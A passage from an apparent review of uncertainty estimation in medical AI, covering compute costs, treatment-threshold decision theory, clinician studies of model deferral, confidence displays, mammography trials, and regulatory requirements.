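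The main risk of distilling an ensemble into a single network is losing the disagreement between the ensemble's members. If two networks give a patient risks of 95% and 5%, a network that learns only their average will output 50%, the same as for a patient to whom both gave 50%. Developers can train the network to reproduce the spread as well, but because it learns that spread from the patients used for distillation, it may not reproduce the ensemble's disagreement about an unusual patient.

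A network can also learn its own noise level. Sizemore and Liang's version outputs a prediction and a confidence level for every pixel in a single pass. On images of cell nuclei, it ranked errors better (0.032, where lower is better) than an ensemble of five networks (0.047) or 20 dropout passes (0.048). Its outlines overlapped slightly less with the true ones than the ensemble's did (0.904 compared with 0.911).

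The new method had a larger lead on CT images, but the comparison was unfair because a setting in the competing methods kept their estimated noise above most of the actual errors. The new method's 90% intervals covered 90.3% of pixels in soft tissue and bone, but only 71% of all pixels. The method also measures mainly aleatoric uncertainty, so it doesn't replace an ensemble for recognising unfamiliar patients.

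Gradient-based scores measure how much a prediction would change if the trained weights changed slightly. If g is the list of these sensitivities and Σ describes the uncertainty in the weights, the variance of the prediction is approximately

gᵀ Σ g.

Σ is too large to compute for a big network. Grünefeld and colleagues therefore assume that all weights are equally uncertain and independent, which reduces the formula to the sum of the squared sensitivities. With three weights and sensitivities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, the score is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09. The scale is arbitrary, so the score is useful only for ranking predictions.

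In *Uncertainty quantification via localized gradients for deep learning-based medical image assessments*, Schott, Pinchuk and colleagues (2024) applied a related score to networks that outline tumours in the liver and bones. Compared with scores based on the networks' probabilities, it raised the AUROC for recognising false alarms by 20% and cut the false positive rate by 26%. They didn't compare it with ensembles or dropout.

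The method needs a separate backward calculation for each tumour, and the patients with bone tumours had a median of 42. Each calculation only has to reach the last few layers, which limits the computation. Unlike averaging an ensemble or dropout passes, the score leaves the network's outlines unchanged, so a hospital can add it to an approved model without validating the outlines again.

### Repeated answers from language models

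Asking a language model the same question 20 times can take from several times to 20 times as much computation as asking once. Suppose that a patient's record is 3,000 tokens long, the answer is 300 tokens long, and writing a token takes five times as much computation as reading one. If reading a token takes one unit of computation, one answer takes 3,000 + 5 × 300 = 4,500 units, and 20 separate requests take 90,000. If the software reads the record once and reuses the result for all 20 answers, the total is 3,000 + 20 × 1,500 = 33,000 units, or about seven times the computation for one answer. But if the model also writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, 20 answers take about 19 times as much computation as one, even when the record is read only once.

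The model can generate the answers in parallel, so a doctor waits only for the slowest one. The software must also group free-text answers by meaning, which for 20 answers may require comparing all 190 pairs.

The benefit of repeated answers varies between models, as Han and colleagues found in their ultrasound study. Before routinely generating 20 answers per question, a hospital should test whether they give better uncertainty estimates than the model's stated confidence, which adds only a few tokens.

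Gradient scores would require less computation, but they need access to the model's weights, which the developers of most leading models don't release. The scores have also performed poorly so far. Grünefeld and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.63 for predicting correct answers on TruthfulQA, where several answers may seem plausible, and close to 0.5 on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall.

### Where cost still matters in 2026

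For routine scans, computation is no longer a good reason to leave out uncertainty estimates. Most developers also have enough computing power to train an ensemble of ordinary medical networks. *VIDS-Seg* (2026) trained an ensemble of ten heart-ultrasound networks, each in at most eight hours on one graphics processor.

Computation remains a limit in three situations. Live guidance on portable equipment leaves little time for repeated passes unless the networks are small. Hospitals can't afford to train very large models even once, so they depend on the developer to provide an ensemble. Running a language model 20 times for every question takes a lot of computation when it searches a patient's record and reasons at length each time.

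Small amounts of extra computation also add up when a hospital analyses every scan. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) combined several programs that outline part of the brain and found that the choice of programs strongly affected both accuracy and carbon emissions. A larger ensemble is therefore not always worth the extra computation.

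Confirming diagnoses can take longer than computing the estimates. Checking a hospital's coverage requires about 380 patients. Computing their estimates takes 13 minutes at 2 seconds per scan, but confirming their diagnoses takes 32 hours if a clinician has to spend five minutes on each.

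## Do uncertainty estimates improve clinical decisions, and are they in use?

Computing and checking uncertainty estimates is worth a hospital's time only if they lead to better decisions, which depends partly on what the doctor can do next. If the only choice is whether to treat, the average predicted risk is enough. The uncertainty around that risk matters when the doctor can also order another test, ask a colleague or wait.

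### The treatment threshold

Suppose a doctor must either treat a patient now or do nothing. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease, B the benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Compared with doing nothing, treatment has an expected gain of

p × B − (1 − p) × H.

This is positive when

p > H / (H + B).

If the benefit is four times the harm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4) = 20%. The 2% threshold that Yusufujiang and colleagues used for blood clots makes sense if the benefit of catching a clot is 49 times the harm of a false alarm.

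Now suppose that the risk itself is uncertain. Patient A's risk is 25%, while patient B's is equally likely to be 5% or 45%, which also averages 25%. With H = 1 and B = 4, treating patient A has an expected gain of 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25. For patient B, the gain is −0.75 if the risk is 5% and 1.25 if it is 45%, which also averages 0.25 because the gain is linear in p. The doctor should treat both patients, and knowing that B's risk is less certain would not change that.

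But the doctor does need the right average. A single network might give patient B a risk of 5%, and the doctor would then wrongly withhold treatment. An ensemble can therefore improve a decision by averaging several predictions, even if nobody looks at how much they differ.

### When more information is available

Suppose a specialist could work out whether patient B's risk is 5% or 45%. The doctor would treat only if it were 45%, so the expected gain would be (0 + 1.25)/2 = 0.625 instead of 0.25. The specialist's opinion is therefore worth 0.375, and the doctor should ask for it if the cost and delay do less harm than that. The opinion would be worth nothing for patient A, whose risk is already known.

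A conclusive test for the disease, such as a biopsy, would by contrast let the doctor treat only patients who have it, for an expected gain of 0.25 × 4 = 1. The test is therefore worth 0.75 for both patients, despite the difference in spread. A wide spread is a reason to find out which of the plausible risks is right, but it doesn't make a conclusive test more valuable.

The specialist's opinion can change the decision only if the spread also crosses the treatment threshold. If patient B's risk were either 22% or 28%, the doctor would treat in both cases.

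This complicates the advice of Kompa and colleagues, who would flag a heart patient with a 65% risk and a standard deviation of 15.3 points, but not one with a 55% risk and a standard deviation of 7.6 points. If the threshold for treatment is 20%, both patients are well above it and more information would probably only cause delay. If the threshold is 50% and the spread follows a bell curve, the chance that the true risk is below the threshold is 16% for the flagged patient and 26% for the other. More information is worth slightly more for the flagged patient, because an error would usually be larger, but a rule based only on spread would exclude the other patient, who needs it almost as much.

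Whether a model should defer to a clinician also depends on how the harm of a mistake compares with the burden of a review. In one rule that Kompa and colleagues describe, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and α for deferral. If the model gives its most likely diagnosis a probability of p, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − p, so it should defer when p is below 1 − α. For example, if the penalty for deferral is a tenth of the penalty for a mistake, the model should defer whenever p is below 90%.

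In medicine, the two kinds of mistake rarely cost the same. Suppose that a review costs c and always finds the right answer. It is worthwhile when c is less than both the expected cost of treating, (1 − p) × H, and the expected cost of not treating, p × B. That gives

c/B < p < 1 − c/H.

With H = 1, B = 4 and c = 0.4, the model should defer patients whose risk is between 10% and 60%. A rule based on entropy would defer different patients because entropy is highest at a 50% risk. It would defer a patient with a 75% risk (0.81 bits) before one with a 12% risk (0.53 bits), although only the second needs a review.

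### Should doctors see an interval around a patient's risk?

Kompa and colleagues argue that uncertainty estimates should improve clinical decisions, and compare medical predictions with hurricane forecasts. A forecast that shows a cone of possible paths helps officials prepare for more than the most likely landfall. Similarly, a doctor who sees that a prediction is uncertain can request more blood tests or examine the patient again.

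*Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* uses conformal prediction to predict whether a patient with advanced lung cancer will respond to treatment. If the prediction set contains both response and non-response, the measurements are not enough to predict which will occur. For such a patient, the paper recommends closer monitoring or more biomarker tests, and advises against changing treatment based on the prediction.

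The argument against showing intervals uses the same algebra as the treatment threshold. If the only choice is whether to treat, the doctor needs only the patient's mean predicted risk, and an interval could lead to a worse decision. Suppose the threshold is 20% and a patient's predicted risk is 15%, with an interval from 5% to 35%. A cautious doctor might treat because of the 35%, although treatment would on average do this patient more harm than good.

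An interval can also lead a doctor to think a prediction is far more stable than it is. If the interval reflects only the sampling of patients, it misses most of the variation that Barreñada and colleagues found between models for ovarian tumours.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different situations. A reasonable compromise would be to show every patient's average risk and add a warning only when the plausible risks fall on both sides of the threshold and the doctor can find out more.

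Another problem is that prediction sets list diagnoses without their probabilities, which doctors need to apply a treatment threshold. In the earlier example, the set contained only pneumonia, but the model also gave a 3% probability to a clot in the lung. If doctors investigate possible clots when the risk is 2% or higher, they should investigate this one, even though it isn't in the set. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) compares prediction sets with calibrated probabilities and concludes that the best way to use a set is "underdefined".

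Prediction sets can also include too many classes. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for abnormal cervical cells with labels from several experts. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included others that the experts considered unlikely.

### What clinicians do when a model defers

Simulations of deferral usually assume that clinicians who get no prediction decide as they would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025). Each clinician assessed nine real patients with acute respiratory failure, judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was contributing to it, and chose treatments.

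Clinicians assessed the first three patients without AI. For the other six, half the clinicians saw all of a model's predictions. The other half saw only the predictions that were mostly right, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest. The table covers only the conditions for which the model was mostly wrong.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Missed, of conditions present | False alarms, of conditions absent |
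|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 39% | 27% |
| The wrong predictions | 56% | 44% | 43% |
| "The model defers to you" | 64% | 46% | 21% |

Deferral prevented most of the accuracy loss caused by wrong predictions. But it seems to have led to more missed diagnoses and fewer false alarms than without AI. The increase in missed diagnoses could be due to chance. The increase in missed treatments was larger (35% in relative terms) and statistically significant.

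A change like this can do harm even when accuracy hardly changes. Suppose that half the patients have the condition and that a missed diagnosis is four times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the average harm per decision is 0.5 × 0.39 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.92 without AI, 1.03 with deferral, and 1.10 with wrong predictions.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have taken the message to mean the condition was absent, although everyone in that group first had to confirm they understood it. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention to other diagnoses. Clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred, and the researchers think this may have led them to second-guess their first impressions.

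The study tested an almost ideal form of deferral, because the researchers knew the right answers when they chose which 28 of the model's 135 predictions to hide. The model was right on only about 10% of those 28. An uncertainty score would hide more correct predictions and leave more wrong ones visible, so deferral would probably prevent less harm. Kompa and colleagues also suggest that a model could defer and still display its prediction, which this study didn't test.

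Another drawback of deferral is that it can't improve doctors' decisions about the patients who worry them most. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) note in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that AI tools tend to be most accurate on straightforward cases, where experts need little help, and leave them without support on complex ones. A model that defers its difficult cases withholds support by design, which protects doctors from bad advice.

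### Showing pharmacists how sure the model is

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of showing users a model's uncertainty. Thirty US pharmacists compared photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images and accepted or rejected each bottle. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles without AI and 100 with it. For the AI-assisted checks, half saw only the network's prediction of whether the pills matched. The other half also saw a histogram of 50 probabilities from Monte Carlo dropout.

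The table gives the share of correct decisions. The second column shows how many of the 100 bottles with AI advice were of each kind.

| Bottle and advice | Bottles | No AI | AI only | AI with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drug, AI accepts | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI rejects | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong drug, AI rejects | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI accepts | 2 | – | 76.7% | 83.3% |
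| All | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Both kinds of AI help improved accuracy, but the histogram did not improve it further. Lester and colleagues emphasise that the histogram protected pharmacists when the AI accepted the wrong drug. That result is very uncertain because only two bottles were of this kind, each checked by 15 pharmacists per group. The reported 83.3% and 76.7% are therefore 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30.

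The clearer pattern is that when the AI's advice was right, pharmacists who saw the histogram rejected more bottles, both those with the wrong drug and those with the correct one. The balance between these effects depends on how common wrong drugs are, and they were much more common in the experiment than in a pharmacy. The researchers also lowered the network's accuracy from 98.5% to 79% so that pharmacists would see enough bad advice.

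Suppose instead that 150 of 10,000 bottles contain the wrong drug and the AI's advice is always right. At the rates in the table, the histogram would help pharmacists catch about six more errors but lead them to reject about 500 more correctly filled bottles. That could be worthwhile, because a second look at a bottle is quick and the wrong drug can be dangerous. But pharmacists who rarely see an error might behave differently from those in the trial, where nearly a quarter of the bottles contained the wrong drug.

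Pharmacists who saw the histogram also decided faster than the others in every situation except when the AI rejected the right drug.

### Faster work and greater trust

Uncertainty maps may save time for doctors who correct a network's outlines. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025) asked four radiation oncologists in Sweden to correct outlines of the prostate and rectum on 35 MRI scans. At least four weeks later, the oncologists corrected the same outlines again, this time with a coloured map of the disagreement among ten networks.

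Three of the four oncologists worked 14% to 33% faster with the uncertainty map, saving about one to two minutes per patient. The fourth only estimated the time taken. In areas where the networks agreed closely, the oncologists changed half as many points as before.

However, everyone worked without the map first, so some of the time saved may have come from practice or from remembering the scans. The reduction in edits is good only if the outlines in those areas were right. The chest X-ray experiments showed that networks can make the same mistake, and a map of their disagreement would then draw doctors' attention away from that mistake. One oncologist raised a similar concern, that less experienced colleagues might hesitate to correct outlines outside the coloured areas.

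Studies that measure trust are harder to interpret. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians rated their trust in a network's outlines at 3.8 out of 5 when they saw its uncertainty and 3.2 when they didn't. They also reviewed each case faster with the uncertainty shown, in 39 seconds instead of 45. But more trust is an improvement only where the outlines are good, because doctors who trust bad outlines more will miss more errors.

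*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that clinicians trusted a model's high-confidence predictions no more than its low-confidence ones, although trust should ideally rise and fall with the model's confidence. Clinicians saw the model's confidence along with an explanation of its diagnosis. Their average trust was 6.95 for high-confidence predictions and 6.96 for low-confidence ones. Trust depended much more on whether they agreed with the diagnosis (7.55 when they did and 4.8 when they didn't).

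### Confidence scores or a record on similar cases?

Another option is to tell doctors how often the model has been right about similar patients. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) recommend this for clinical software, based on a study of 272 people in which showing the AI's accuracy on similar past cases improved decisions, but showing its overall accuracy did not.

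In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), US adults recruited online guessed whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year. The participants weren't clinicians, and the task wasn't medical. The study compared four ways of presenting an AI's advice against a condition with no AI. The AI was correct for 80% of the 40 people.

| What participants saw | Average score |
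|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction, after being told that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Showing people the AI's accuracy on similar cases helped compared with no AI, but showing ordinary confidence scores helped at least as much, so the study is weak evidence for moving "beyond" them. The researchers recruited the group without AI separately, so the fairest comparison is with people who saw only the prediction. Confidence scores added 3.5 percentage points over that group, and accuracy on similar cases added 2.5. The standard error of each difference is about 1.7 points, so the first result is borderline and the second could easily be chance.

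Gurney and colleagues also write that information about similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident, but the original results don't support this well. In those cases, people who saw either confidence scores or accuracy on similar cases followed the wrong advice more often than people who saw only the prediction. They followed it slightly less often with accuracy on similar cases than with confidence scores, but the difference was not statistically significant.

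Reporting a model's accuracy on similar cases still deserves a test with doctors, because "right in 82% of nodules like this one" is easier to check than a network's confidence. Developers would need roughly 250 similar cases with known diagnoses to measure a rate of about 80% to within 5 percentage points, so this approach would work best for common conditions.

### Whose uncertainty? Two studies of breast screening

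Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, tested a rule under which AI decides the uncertain cases. Four radiologists in Iran, with two to five years of mammography experience, each read 300 examinations. They recorded a first opinion, which they could revise after seeing the AI's findings. The researchers used these readings to calculate how several ways of combining the radiologists' opinions with the AI's findings would perform.

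| Who decides | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 0.830 | 67.3% | 87.3% | 18.9% |
| Radiologist after seeing the AI's findings | 0.840 | 70.5% | 86.5% | – |
| The same, but AI decides uncertain cases | 0.843 | 70.5% | 91.1% | 15.9% |
| Whichever is more suspicious, with one exception | 0.884 | 83.9% | 81.5% | 25.8% |

In this study, the "uncertain" cases were those in which the radiologist, not the AI, was unsure. Radiologists could rate a breast as needing more imaging or as probably benign, and the rule left the decision to the AI in those cases. The four radiologists used these ratings at rates from 8.5% to 22.6%. The study therefore shows what may happen when an unsure doctor defers to a model, but it doesn't test whether a model can detect its own mistakes.

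Compared with simply showing radiologists the AI's findings, the rule raised AUROC by only 0.003 and left sensitivity unchanged. Its main benefit was fewer false alarms. The abstract reports the specificity of 91.1% for the strategy in the last row, but in the detailed results it belongs to the rule for uncertain cases. The abstract also gives the radiologists' unaided sensitivity as 54.8%, which is based on a different way of counting uncertain readings and makes the improvement look much larger.

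No radiologist worked under the rule, and one who knew that the AI would decide every uncertain case might call more or fewer cases uncertain. One in five examinations in the test showed cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. The researchers also left out cases that experts had first rated probably benign, which are likely among those where a rule about uncertainty matters most.

The strongest evidence that AI can improve breast screening comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and did so without raising more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

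The Swedish trial tested AI-supported reading as a whole, not the effect of a formal uncertainty estimate. The program gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. That fits the calculation for patients A and B, in which the value of a conclusive test depended only on the average risk. A well-chosen risk score may be enough to decide who gets a second reader. To find out whether an uncertainty estimate adds anything, researchers would have to compare the same program with and without one.

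### How far has the practice spread?

Research on uncertainty methods has grown much faster than research on their use. *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare* (Loftus, Shickel and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 30 studies, 24 of them on medical images. Most used Monte Carlo dropout. Few of the studies used the estimates to help patients or clinicians decide when to trust a model, and they reported their results too differently for the reviewers to combine them. Seoni and colleagues reviewed many more studies in 2023, but Lechuga López and colleagues still wrote in 2025 that uncertainty quantification was not common practice in clinical applications.

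Tests with clinicians are recent. Jabbour and colleagues describe their 2025 experiment as the first to test deferral in real diagnostic and treatment decisions. Rogowski and colleagues, also writing in 2025, knew of no earlier study of how uncertainty maps affect oncologists' work. Neither study followed patients to see whether their health improved.

Hospitals have also been slow to adopt other kinds of AI decision support. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of AI decision support and found that it sometimes improved decisions and sometimes didn't, often for unclear reasons. Sivaraman and colleagues report that hospitals have not adopted any of the machine-learning systems that recommend treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and attribute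 this to concerns about bias and a poor fit with the way experts decide. An uncertainty estimate might ease the concerns about bias a little, but it wouldn't improve the fit.

Most published evidence for approved devices concerns average performance. Ahmadinejad and colleagues cite US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) documents for two mammography programs, in which radiologists' AUROC rose from 0.833 to 0.863 with Transpara and from 0.794 to 0.840 with Genius AI Detection. These figures help a hospital decide whether to buy a program, but a radiologist can't use them to identify which individual results may be wrong.

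Official requirements also focus on groups of patients:

- TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for papers on prediction models, asks researchers to report calibration and to give confidence intervals for a model's performance.
- The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the instructions for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to state how accurate the system is.
- Principles that the FDA published with the Canadian and British regulators in 2021 call for clear information about performance in relevant subgroups, the training data and known limitations.

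A confidence interval for a model's AUROC shows how precisely researchers have measured the model's average performance. It narrows as they test the model on more patients, even if predictions for individual patients remain unstable. A developer could meet all of these requirements without providing uncertainty estimates for individual patients, so a hospital that wants them should ask for them before buying the software.
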